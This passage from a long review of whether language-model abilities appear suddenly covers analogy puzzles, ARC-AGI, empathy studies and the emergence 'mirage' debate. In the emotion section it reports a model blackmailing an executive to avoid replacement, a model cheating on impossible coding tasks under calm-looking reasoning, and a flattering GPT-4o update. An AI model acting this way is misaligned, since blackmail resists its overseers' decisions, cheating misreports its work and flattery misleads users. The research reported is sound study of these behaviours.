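| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 19.5 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

Lewis and Mitchell reproduced GPT-3's original letter-string results, so neither side disputes that it did well with the normal alphabet. They found that GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3 on those problems and no better than GPT-3.5 on the number grids. Improvement in this kind of reasoning therefore doesn't explain why GPT-4 looked like a leap in the spring of 2023.

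### Whether the model could not reason or could not count

Webb and his co-authors answered their critics in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025), arguing that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. To find the letter two places after r, a solver has to locate r in an unfamiliar list and count from there, and language models were known to be bad at counting. When asked how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time.

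The researchers then tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it wrote code that converted each letter to its position in the alphabet, and it then solved the problems about as well as people. Ordinary GPT-4 got 21.7% right. When they told the code-running version not to use code, its score fell to 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code. Letting GPT-4 reason in words before answering helped less.

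This is good evidence that counting was a large part of GPT-4's difficulty with the shuffled alphabet. It supports the original claim about GPT-3 less strongly, because Webb and colleagues did not retest that model. A critic could also say that the code turned a strange problem into a familiar one about numbers. Webb and colleagues reply that people solve unfamiliar problems in much the same way, by finding a more familiar way to represent them.

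Counting can't explain GPT-4's lower score on the number grids with the blank moved, because those grids involve no alphabet. GPT-4 located the blank in all nine of Lewis and Mitchell's checks, yet its score on the full problems fell by 33 points. Perhaps a blank at the end suits a model trained to continue text, because the answer is what comes next. In the story test, the order of the options also affected GPT-4's answers. In Webb and colleagues' original data, it chose the right story 89% of the time when that story came first and 61% when it came second.

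The critics showed that the model's high score on the original problems did not carry over to slightly different formats, but not that it had merely memorised answers. It also did well on number grids in a format new to it, and kept its score when symbols replaced the digits. Hodel and West warned against using comparisons with people to settle whether the model could reason by analogy. Adults would presumably beat children on these problems, but that would not mean children can't reason by analogy.

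### Improvising with everyday objects

Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a problem from a study of children, in which the task was to use objects such as a walking cane and a cardboard tube to move gumballs into a bowl that was out of reach. They first gave it a story about a genie with a similar problem. GPT-3 could match parts of the story to parts of the problem, but its solutions were elaborate and mostly made no mechanical sense.

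*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger test of this kind, named after the television hero who escapes from danger with household objects. GPT-4 wrote its 1,683 problems and people checked them. About a fifth are impossible, and the solver is supposed to recognise this. In one of the solvable problems, a hotel guest wants to heat a slice of pizza without a microwave. The available objects include an iron, an electric kettle, foil and a hairdryer, and the iron must not touch the food. GPT-4 suggested wrapping the pizza in foil and heating it with steam from the kettle. A person suggested wrapping it in foil and ironing it, which is quicker.

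On a sample of 323 problems, people were right 65.1% of the time and GPT-4 62.4%. GPT-4 gave workable solutions more often than people did (60.3% of all problems against 55.2%), but people scored higher overall because they were much better at recognising impossible problems.

GPT-3.5 scored 40.6%, almost 22 points below GPT-4. But GPT-3.5 also misjudged whether a problem was solvable 37.8% of the time, compared with 10.8% for GPT-4, and Tian and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 as giving up too readily on difficult problems. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from GPT-4 giving up less often, a tendency that a company can change through tuning.

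The comparison across sizes shows no such leap. Meta's Llama 2 scored 35.5% with 7 billion parameters, 42.0% with 13 billion and 41.2% with 70 billion. The two larger models beat the smallest mainly because they were better at recognising which problems were solvable. Tian and colleagues concluded that scale alone did little for creative problem-solving, at least in this range. The comparison covers only three sizes from one family, so a jump in a larger model remains possible.

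They also sorted the errors in 200 GPT-4 solutions that human judges had marked as unworkable:

| Error | Example | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Using an object in a way that can't work | Stapling duct tape onto broken glasses | 42.4% |
| Failing to achieve the goal | Cutting up a comforter to save space in a suitcase | 17.7% |
| Using an object that isn't available | – | 16.9% |
| Misjudging space | Putting a shoe box inside a DVD case | 10.8% |
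| Ignoring a stated restriction | – | 9.5% |

Most of these mistakes, such as stapling tape to glasses, show a lack of physical common sense, not a lack of imagination. Tang and Kejriwal (2024) found a similar divide in their review of earlier studies, *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*. Models did well at storytelling but struggled with creative tasks that depended on real-world context. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check whether each step was physically possible and revise its answer, the share of unworkable solutions fell by 9.7 percentage points. The same instruction did not help Llama 2 or Anthropic's Claude 2.

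### The argument that models only imitate

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, argued that these models are like writing, libraries and the internet, which pass on what people already know, and that people were wrong to think of the models as intelligent agents. On this view, a model can be extremely good at imitation without being able to discover anything new. They tested whether models could find new uses for objects and work out unfamiliar cause-and-effect relationships, and compared their answers with children's. They concluded that this kind of innovation may require more than large amounts of text and images.

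Big Think's *Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task* illustrates the argument with a world in which only birds can fly. According to the article, a language model in that world would never come up with an airplane. Yiu told the Association for Psychological Science that models can summarise conventional wisdom but can't improve on it as a young child can.

Their case rests largely on how children learn. A child can find out what a toy does by pressing it, dropping it or taking it apart, then trying something else depending on what happens. A model trained only to predict text learns from records of what people tried. This would explain the stapled tape, since someone who has used a stapler knows what staples can't go through.

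The MacGyver results make the strongest version of the argument hard to accept, because GPT-4 gave workable answers to unusual problems about as often as people. But one of the answers, rolling dough with a wine bottle, may already have been described online, and a model trained on that description would not need to invent it. The airplane example is even harder to test, since every large model's training data includes text about airplanes. Yiu and colleagues also left open the possibility that machines could innovate, suggesting only that this might require more than language and image data. Testing that idea requires problems a solver can explore by trial and error, which none of the 2023 tests of analogy or improvisation offered.

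### The ARC-AGI puzzles

ARC-AGI is a series of tests, first released in 2019, designed to be easy for people and hard for AI systems. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. In a simple task, the first grid of each pair might contain green outlines, and the second might be the same but with every enclosed space filled in yellow. The solver has to work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

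*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced a harder version, keeping only evaluation tasks that at least two people had solved. In May 2025 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 53.0% on the first version but 3.0% on the second. The paper treats anything below 5% as noise, so o3 had not clearly shown any ability on the new tasks. In July 2026 another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.5%.

This rise is far larger than any in the studies of analogy or improvisation, but scores started at almost zero partly because the test's makers looked for puzzles that the models of the time could not solve. On the same day in May 2025, o3 looked moderately capable on the first version of the test and helpless on the second. People also cannot easily tell which puzzles the next model will solve. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the tests, cites evidence from similar puzzles that people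 and AI systems find different things difficult.

The two scores are also fourteen months apart, and many new models came out in between. They show that models became much better at these puzzles, but not whether the improvement was sudden or gradual.

The third version, released in March 2026, comes closer to the kind of exploration that Yiu and colleagues had in mind. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the test's organisers, describes it as the first major change of format since 2019. The solver plays a simple game instead of studying finished examples, and has to find out the goal and what its actions do by trying things. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an early preview in which each game had eight to ten levels and every new level introduced new rules.

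Scoring depends on how many actions the solver needs. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for a completed level is:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

The human baseline comes from good human players. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. In the preview, the organisers ranked programs by the number of levels they completed and counted actions only to break ties.

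The squaring makes it hard to tell how much the models improved. The last column below gives the calculated number of actions a model would have needed, relative to the baseline, if it had completed every level with the same efficiency.

| Date | Model | Score | Actions if it completed every level |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 14 times the baseline |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 1.8 times |
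| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | 1.3 times |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, adapted harness | 99.9% | about the same |

The lowest scores may have come mostly from levels that the models never finished. A score of 0.50% could mean that a model finished almost no levels, or that it finished all of them very slowly. Counting completed levels separately would distinguish the two.

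A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, sending it what is on the screen and carrying out its moves. The ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026), which runs the test, published both of Astra's scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its standard harness is the same for every company's models, so 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparisons. The adapted harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage which information stays available to the model during the game. With it, the same model scored 37 points higher without further training, much as GPT-4 solved the shuffled-alphabet problems once it could run code. The higher score may be the relevant one for someone who wants the puzzles solved, but it is less useful for judging whether the model itself made a leap, because it includes help that earlier models did not have.

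Even the standard scores do not show why the newer models did better. The models come from different companies and differ in much more than size. Developers can also train models on large numbers of similar puzzles and games. Keeping the test questions private prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising the type of problem. Pang and colleagues' proposal for theory of mind would work here too. Researchers would give an older model extra practice on similar games, then measure how far its score rises on new ones.

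## From 2023: emotional language and empathy

The best-known evidence that models had become emotionally fluent was a transcript rather than a test score. Unlike an answer to an analogy puzzle, a declaration of love can't be marked right or wrong.

### Bing's long conversations

Bing's chatbot wrote angry as well as affectionate messages in February 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that it told testers the year was 2022, then told them to change their attitude when they tried to correct it. Its messages to Roose included fantasies about hacking computers and spreading misinformation, and a wish to become human.

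On 17 February Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions could "confuse" the model. Only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so few users could have had one as long as Roose's. Four days later Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day (Comeau, 2023, *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*).

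A language model can produce such talk by continuing a text plausibly. At each turn, its input includes the conversation so far. If a user asks about a hidden dark self, a plausible reply resembles fiction about a machine with secret wishes. If one reply declares love, a plausible next reply stays on the subject, as a lovesick character usually would. Starting a new session clears the earlier text. This would explain why shorter sessions helped, but Microsoft didn't report in its notice how often short and long conversations had gone wrong.

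Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives a more general reason, close to Nolfi's point that good prediction depends on other skills. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so representing emotions helps a model predict text. When developers later train the model to play an assistant, they can't specify its every reaction, and the model may fill the gaps with human reactions learned from its training text.

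### What "emotionally fluent" can mean

People use "emotionally fluent" to mean four things. A model can produce emotional wording, as Bing's did. It can recognise emotion in a text, such as grief in a story about a funeral. Readers can find its replies empathic. It can also have internal representations of emotion, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to fear, joy and so on.

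None of these shows that a model feels anything. A greeting card can contain loving words though the card feels nothing, and a doctor can recognise panic while staying calm. Readers judge empathy from the words and from who they think wrote them. A pattern that corresponds to fear may represent the fear of a character in a story. Even a model with all four could have learned them from human writing, which is how Manyika explained Bard's story about the baby shoes.

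### ChatGPT on a test of emotional awareness

In the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale, test-takers read 20 situations and describe how they and another person would feel in each. Answers that mention only physical sensations score low, those that name an emotion score higher, and those that name several at once score higher still. To get the full five points, an answer must distinguish one person's mixed feelings from the other's.

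*ChatGPT outperforms humans in emotional awareness evaluations* (Elyoseph, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues, 2023) reports that the free version of ChatGPT scored 85 out of 100 on the test in January 2023, with a new chat for each situation. In an earlier study of 750 French people, men averaged 56 and women 59. When the researchers repeated the test in February, ChatGPT scored 98. Two psychologists rated how well the emotions fitted the situations and gave an average of 9.76 out of 10. ChatGPT also scored 24 out of 25 on five new situations, so it probably had not just memorised answers.

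The comparison with people is less reliable. The French participants described their own feelings, while ChatGPT described those of "the human", because Elyoseph and colleagues considered it unable to have or report any of its own. The scoring also favours answers that name many feelings, which a chatbot can do easily. In January, ChatGPT's answer about a boss praising someone's work gave each person two feelings. The February answer was longer, adding relief and validation for the employee and gratitude and pride for the boss. Some of the 13-point rise may therefore be due to longer answers.

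OpenAI had updated ChatGPT between the two tests. A third test, on the updated version, gave a score of 96, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the rise. Elyoseph and colleagues guessed that the cause was a software update, more computing for each answer or user feedback. The score changed within a month under the same product name.

*Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* later reported a score of 97 for both GPT-4 and Google's Bard. These scores are so near the maximum that the test cannot show whether newer models are better. Elyoseph and colleagues did not test older or smaller models, so their results do not show whether the ability arrived suddenly.

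### Answers to patients

The most widely cited evidence on empathy came from medicine. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions posted on a Reddit forum in October 2022 and answered by a verified physician. In December they put the same questions to ChatGPT. Three health professionals then compared each pair of answers without being told which came from the physician and which from ChatGPT.

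The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of the 585 comparisons. On a scale from 1 to 5, ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.65 for empathy, and the physicians' averaged 2.15. Answers with an average rating of 4 or more counted as "empathetic", and 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers met that cutoff, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. This tenfold difference seems more dramatic than the 1.5-point gap in average ratings because it depends on where the researchers set the cutoff.

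One person had splashed bleach in one eye and feared going blind. The physician replied in three short sentences that the person would probably be fine, should flush the eye and could call Poison Control. ChatGPT began by saying it was sorry to hear about the accident, then explained how to rinse the eye and when to seek help. ChatGPT's answer scored 4.67 for empathy, and the physician's scored 2.33.

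Length could explain ChatGPT's lead, since its answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52. Ayers and colleagues checked this by looking only at longer physician answers. ChatGPT's share of preferences fell to 71.4% when the physician's answer was longer than the median, and to 62.0% for the longest quarter. But that quarter started at only about 62 words, so most of these answers were probably still much shorter than ChatGPT's. Length clearly mattered, but the check can't show whether ChatGPT would have kept its lead against answers as long as its own.

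The raters were also co-authors of the study, and no patients took part. Each answer was a single reply, whereas a patient's own doctor might know their history and could ask them questions. The study compared a chatbot with volunteers answering strangers online, which is a lower standard than a good doctor with time to talk.

Later studies mostly found a similar advantage or a tie. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, covers eight studies that measured empathy, and only one found no significant difference. In another, 64 patients rated answers to 100 questions without knowing the source. GPT-4's answers averaged 4.18 for empathy, compared with 2.70 for the physicians' answers.

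But the advantage depends on the chatbot and the setting. In *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, which used Chinese questions from autistic patients, ChatGPT averaged 3.64 for empathy, physicians 3.13 and the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot 3.11. *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* asked a patient panel to rate replies to messages from people with cancer. For questions about patient education, physicians and the chatbot had the same median empathy score of 4, though physicians received slightly more high ratings. For medical decisions, the panel rated the chatbot slightly trustworthy or worse 49% of the time, compared with 7% for physicians.

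### When readers think a machine wrote the reply

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, separated the effect of the words from the effect of the supposed author. They took 65 of the Reddit questions and showed each of 1,454 American adults one question with one answer. They told some participants that a physician had written the answer and others that a chatbot had, regardless of who actually wrote it. Participants imagined being the patient and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5.

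| Actual author | Told that a physician wrote it | Told that a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's wording raised ratings by about a point and the physician's name by about a third of a point, so readers gave the highest ratings to ChatGPT's answers when they were attributed to a physician. These raters were not co-authors, which removes one objection to the original study, but they read the same kind of answers, with the same difference in length.

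The effect of the label is less certain than the effect of the wording. Ruben and colleagues excluded anyone who could not recall the supposed author, and the groups told the author was a chatbot ended up about half the size of the others. If more people in those groups failed the check, those who remained may have differed from the other participants in ways that affected their ratings.

Eleven students, who did not know that any of the answers came from a chatbot, also checked the text for specific features. They found more reassurance, more acknowledgement of the patient's feelings and more signs of listening in ChatGPT's answers than in the physicians'. On a three-point scale of how rushed the answers seemed, the physicians averaged 2.42 and ChatGPT 1.11. Both language models and busy doctors can learn to write this way.

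Ruben and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024). When people didn't know who had written a reply, they felt more "heard" after a chatbot's than after a person's. Once they learned the author, those who had a chatbot's reply felt less heard than those who had a person's. Learning the author doesn't change the text, so ratings like these partly measure what people believe about machines.

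### Emotion representations inside models

None of these studies looked inside a model. In April 2026 Anthropic researchers described how emotion concepts work inside one of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories per emotion. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes text. They then calculated:

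emotion vector = average activation for one emotion's stories − average activation across all the emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. The researchers also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text. The remaining direction in the network's activity should correspond to an emotion such as fear.

To check that the vectors responded to more than emotional words, the researchers took a message in which a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain and changed only the dose, raising it from safe to dangerous. As the dose rose, activity along the "afraid" vector increased and activity along the "calm" vector fell.

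They also used steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs, to test whether the vectors affected behaviour. In one test the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced. It could read emails revealing that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The released version rarely behaved this way.

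A similar test used programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning remained composed and methodical. An emotion representation can change what a model does without producing any emotional wording, so a calm transcript doesn't rule out that something like desperation is active inside the model. We can also learn little about what was happening in Bing's network from its declarations of love by themselves.

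Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions" and say they don't imply subjective experience. The vectors track whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, including a fictional character's, and the researchers found no lasting pattern of activity that acted as the assistant's own mood.

Critics think even the term "functional emotions" goes too far. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that emotions in living things reorganise attention, the speed of decisions and motivation, whereas Claude's representations change its output without doing all of this. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), steering can't settle the matter, because a model uses its representations of meaning to predict text, so changing one should change the text. Better evidence would be internal structure that tracked the system's own history and could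 not be explained by human emotion concepts in its training data. Both objections concern what to call the vectors, and neither disputes that changing them changes how often the model blackmails or cheats.

### Model size and further training

Some of these internal measures are available for models of several sizes. For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short scenes that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, a kitchen table is set for two, with one plate untouched, the coffee cold, and a photograph beside a small urn. Keeman trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the emotion from the activations of six models with about 1, 8 or 9 billion parameters.

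The probes separated emotional scenes from neutral ones perfectly in every model, even the smallest, so any threshold for simply detecting emotion must lie below the sizes tested. Identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed was harder. The probes scored lower on this than on texts that contained emotion words, by 4.6 to 6.7% in the 1-billion-parameter models and by 1.1 to 1.9% in the larger ones. Size helped with the finer distinction, but no model between 1 and 8 billion parameters was tested, so it is unclear whether the improvement was sudden.

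*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) applied the Anthropic method to Google's Gemma 2 models at three sizes, before and after instruction tuning. It correlated the two main ways in which the 171 emotion vectors differed from one another with people's ratings of how pleasant and how intense 45 of the emotions are. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

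| Parameters | Pleasantness, before tuning | Pleasantness, after | Intensity, before tuning | Intensity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.711 | 0.764 | 0.499 | 0.363 |
| 9 billion | 0.715 | 0.777 | 0.577 | 0.554 |
| 27 billion | 0.720 | 0.772 | 0.668 | 0.578 |

The smallest model already arranged emotions from unpleasant to pleasant about as well as the largest. Agreement on intensity rose with size, without an obvious leap. Part of the arrangement appears in the table of numbers that a model uses to look up tokens, before any layer has processed them. The comparison is flawed, however, because Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one and trained the 27-billion-parameter model from scratch. The smaller models may have learned from the larger one a structure they would not have developed alone.

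Hollowell found one abrupt change between the layers of a single network. In the 27-billion-parameter models, the vector for an emotion typically has little connection with the word for that emotion until halfway through the layers, where the link appears in one step. The smaller models have this link from the first layer. The change concerns how a finished model processes a text, so it isn't evidence for or against abilities appearing suddenly as models grow.

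*Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) found a larger difference between models. The researchers gave Llama models 5,000 descriptions of situations, each followed by "The emotion in this sentence is", and used the probabilities of the next word to arrange emotions in a tree, with broad emotions branching into specific ones. The trees became more complex as the models grew from 8 to 70 to 405 billion parameters, while GPT-2 produced no meaningful tree. The ability may appear with scale, but GPT-2 is also older, was trained on different data, and is far smaller than even the smallest Llama tested.

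*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) likewise reports a strong correlation between model size and some measures of how developed the emotion structure is. Either steady development or a sudden step can produce a correlation that strong. These studies therefore give no good evidence of a sudden jump with scale. They also measure how models represent emotions, and a model that represents grief very well could still write a clumsy letter of condolence.

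Further training can greatly change what a model writes. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after the training that made it an assistant, and found that the emotion vectors mostly responded to the same situations in both versions. But the training increased activity along vectors such as "brooding" and "reflective", and reduced it along "playful" and "enthusiastic". When a user called the model basically perfect, the earlier version replied that it was flattered, while the finished one said such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

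In April 2025, OpenAI's users saw a change in the opposite direction. The company updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days after widespread complaints that the chatbot had become too flattering. Sofroniew and colleagues link this kind of flattery partly to training on human ratings. The chatbot's manner changed abruptly both with the update and with its withdrawal, but neither change required a larger model or a new ability to understand emotion.

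## From April 2023: the argument that scoring creates the jumps

By the spring of 2023, almost all the evidence that abilities appear abruptly in larger models consisted of graphs of test scores. In April, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps in those graphs came from how researchers had marked the answers. Models could improve steadily as they grew while their scores stayed near zero and then shot up. The BIG-bench team and Jason Wei's group had already noticed that more lenient scoring gave smoother curves. Schaeffer and colleagues turned that observation into a formula, which they used to predict how scores would change if they marked the same answers differently. They used "emergent" to mean a change that is both sharp and unpredictable. A change can have one of these properties without the other, which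 became important in the dispute that followed.

### How steady progress can produce a sudden rise

The calculation starts from a scaling law. Suppose that the loss on each token of an answer falls as the number of parameters, N, rises:

loss per token = (N / c)^(−a)

Here c and a are positive constants. Reversing the definition of loss gives the probability p that the model gets a token right:

p = e^(−loss per token)

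As the loss falls smoothly, p rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the answer is k tokens long and gets credit only if every token is right. As with the sixteen answers in Kosinski's tasks, if p is the same for every token and the errors are independent, then:

chance of a fully correct answer = p^k

A more lenient marker could count the wrong tokens instead:

expected number of wrong tokens = k × (1 − p)

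The table compares the two for a five-token answer.

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Fully correct answers | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 86% | 0.15 |

Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token on average, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But the first improvement adds 14 points to the all-or-nothing score, and the second adds 42. Longer answers exaggerate the difference. With 20 tokens, a model with a *p* of 0.7 would get fewer than one answer in a thousand fully right, while a model with a *p* of 0.97 would get more than half right.

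Schaeffer and colleagues assume that errors are independent and the error rate is constant because the resulting curves look like the published ones, though they acknowledge that neither assumption is true. In arithmetic, a model that fails to carry a 1 may get several digits wrong at once. If errors cluster like this, more answers are fully correct than the formula predicts, and the curve is less steep. In the extreme case, where all five tokens are right or wrong together, the all-or-nothing score equals *p* and there is no exaggeration.

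The first step of the calculation is also questionable. Scaling laws describe average loss, but the formula requires the loss on one kind of answer, such as a sum. Ganguli and colleagues had already pointed out that a single skill can change quickly while the average barely moves. The formula therefore shows how steady improvement could look like a jump, but it doesn't show that models' arithmetic improved steadily.

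Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, since the answer is usually a single option. If there are two options and the model's probability for the right one rises from 45% to 55%, the score for that question goes from 0 to 1. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. With two options, squaring the gap for the right one is enough, and the same change lowers the score from about 0.30 to 0.20.

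This explains a jump on one question, but a test may have hundreds. If small models start to get some questions right and only large models get others right, the average score will climb gradually. The average jumps only if models start to get many questions right at about the same size, and all-or-nothing marking doesn't explain why they would.

### Tests too small to detect weak models

A short test can also make a weak ability look like no ability. Suppose a model gets one token in four right. By the formula, it will get a five-token answer fully right about once in a thousand attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it will score exactly zero about nine times in ten:

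chance of scoring zero = 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with estimating whether a coin is fair. After one toss, the observed share of heads can only be 0 or 1, and more tosses allow finer estimates. Similarly, the smallest score above zero on a 100-question test is 1%, so the test can't distinguish a model that is right 0.1% of the time from one that is never right.

Test size is a weaker explanation for the original GPT-3 graphs, because OpenAI used 2,000 problems for each kind of arithmetic. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% would score zero on 2,000 problems only about 14% of the time. Its score would still look like zero on an ordinary graph. The difference wouldn't matter to a user, but it would matter to a forecaster, because a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% between two small models is an early sign that larger ones may succeed.

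### Three tests of the argument

In the most direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. They marked the same answers in two ways. When only exact answers counted, scores for four- and five-digit answers jumped at the largest model. Performance improved steadily with model size when they instead counted how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer.

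They also generated more problems and found that every model did better than chance even when only exact answers counted. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts. Because the same answers were marked both ways, the test clearly shows that marking can change the shape of a curve. It is weaker evidence that the underlying improvement was smooth. There were only four models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so improvement between those two sizes could have been uneven.

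The second test covered far more tasks but used mostly published scores, because outsiders could not run models such as PaLM and Gopher. Schaeffer and colleagues applied the BIG-bench team's breakthroughness formula to the results and found possible jumps under at most 5 of the 39 main metrics. They also found that more than 92% of the BIG-bench cases on Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

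The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench used those two metrics. If nine in ten of all its results used them, we would expect nine in ten of the jumps to use them too. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-bench often marks one task in several ways, so a real jump should have appeared under the other metrics too. They also took tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped and plotted its Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared.

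The paper also warns that some curves would probably look like jumps by chance, because BIG-bench had at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families. It puts the number of combinations at around a million. These figures multiply to only about 88,000, but that is still enough to produce a few jumps by chance.

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps in networks that process images, because as far as they knew, nobody had reported abrupt new abilities in them. Some of these networks compressed and then reconstructed photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only reconstructions whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Other networks classified handwritten characters, and requiring several correct answers in a row produced similar apparent jumps.

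This confirms that a metric can create the appearance of a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps in language models. The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and says that language models may still have others. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news item from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, states as fact in its title what the paper's title asks as a question.

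### When only the exact answer is useful

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei accepted that some jumps disappear under a more lenient metric but denied that this made them unimportant. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it is still useless, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

This is a good reason to care about exact scores, but it doesn't show that the model changed abruptly inside. The two sides were partly answering different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues asked whether the model's output improved suddenly, and Wei asked whether its usefulness did. In the five-token example, a customer who needs fully correct answers would find the model with a *p* of 0.5 useless and the one with a *p* of 0.97 fairly reliable, even if *p* had risen smoothly.

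Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The post then argues that many real tasks have similar thresholds. One bad step can ruin a long chain of reasoning, so the sharp rise comes from the task as well as the scoring. People often don't know how to divide a difficult task into simpler parts until they have solved it, so they may be unable to find the smooth curve in time to predict the sharp rise.

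Predicting the jumps therefore remained a problem, even if each one had a smooth curve behind it. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the mirage paper does not explain which metrics will show abrupt improvement or when, so the abilities are "still unpredictable". Wei wrote that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could forecast exact scores, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that any could.

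He also described results that the formula fits badly. On a task of transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself bends sharply, but the argument depends on it improving smoothly. On some other tasks, scores fall as models grow and then suddenly rise. All-or-nothing marking can't turn steady improvement into a fall, because *p*⁵ rises whenever *p* does. Either the models really got worse before they got better, or something besides the marking was involved.

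Wei was less troubled by the objection that the curve would look smooth if someone trained enough models of intermediate sizes. He agreed that adding one parameter to a model with a million would hardly take it from guessing to 90% accuracy. But he found it notable that scores stayed flat below some size, so extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted the rise. He was defending the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable while largely giving up the claim that they are sudden.

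### Problems with the new measures

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* questions whether counting wrong tokens is a sensible way to score arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If each digit is a token and a model answers 2724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. Conversely, if the right answer is 10000 and the model answers 9999, every digit is wrong but the answer is off by only 1.

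Token distance is therefore a poor measure of arithmetic ability, though it is better for measuring gradual change in a model's output, since the model generates its answer token by token. But a model can also get more digits right without getting better at adding. It might learn that the sum of two four-digit numbers has four or five digits, or that two even numbers have an even sum, and its token distance would improve before it could add at all.

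The survey's next objection is to the logarithmic vertical axis on the graph that Schaeffer and colleagues made with the additional problems. On that axis, the distance from 0.1% to 1% is the same as the distance from 10% to 100%. On several of the harder problems, accuracy rose from below 10% to almost 100% between the second-largest model and the largest. The rise looks like one more step in a steady climb on the graph, but a user would see a model that usually failed replaced by one that almost always succeeded.

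The choice of axis is not simply a trick, however. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives:

log(chance of a fully correct answer) = −k × loss per token

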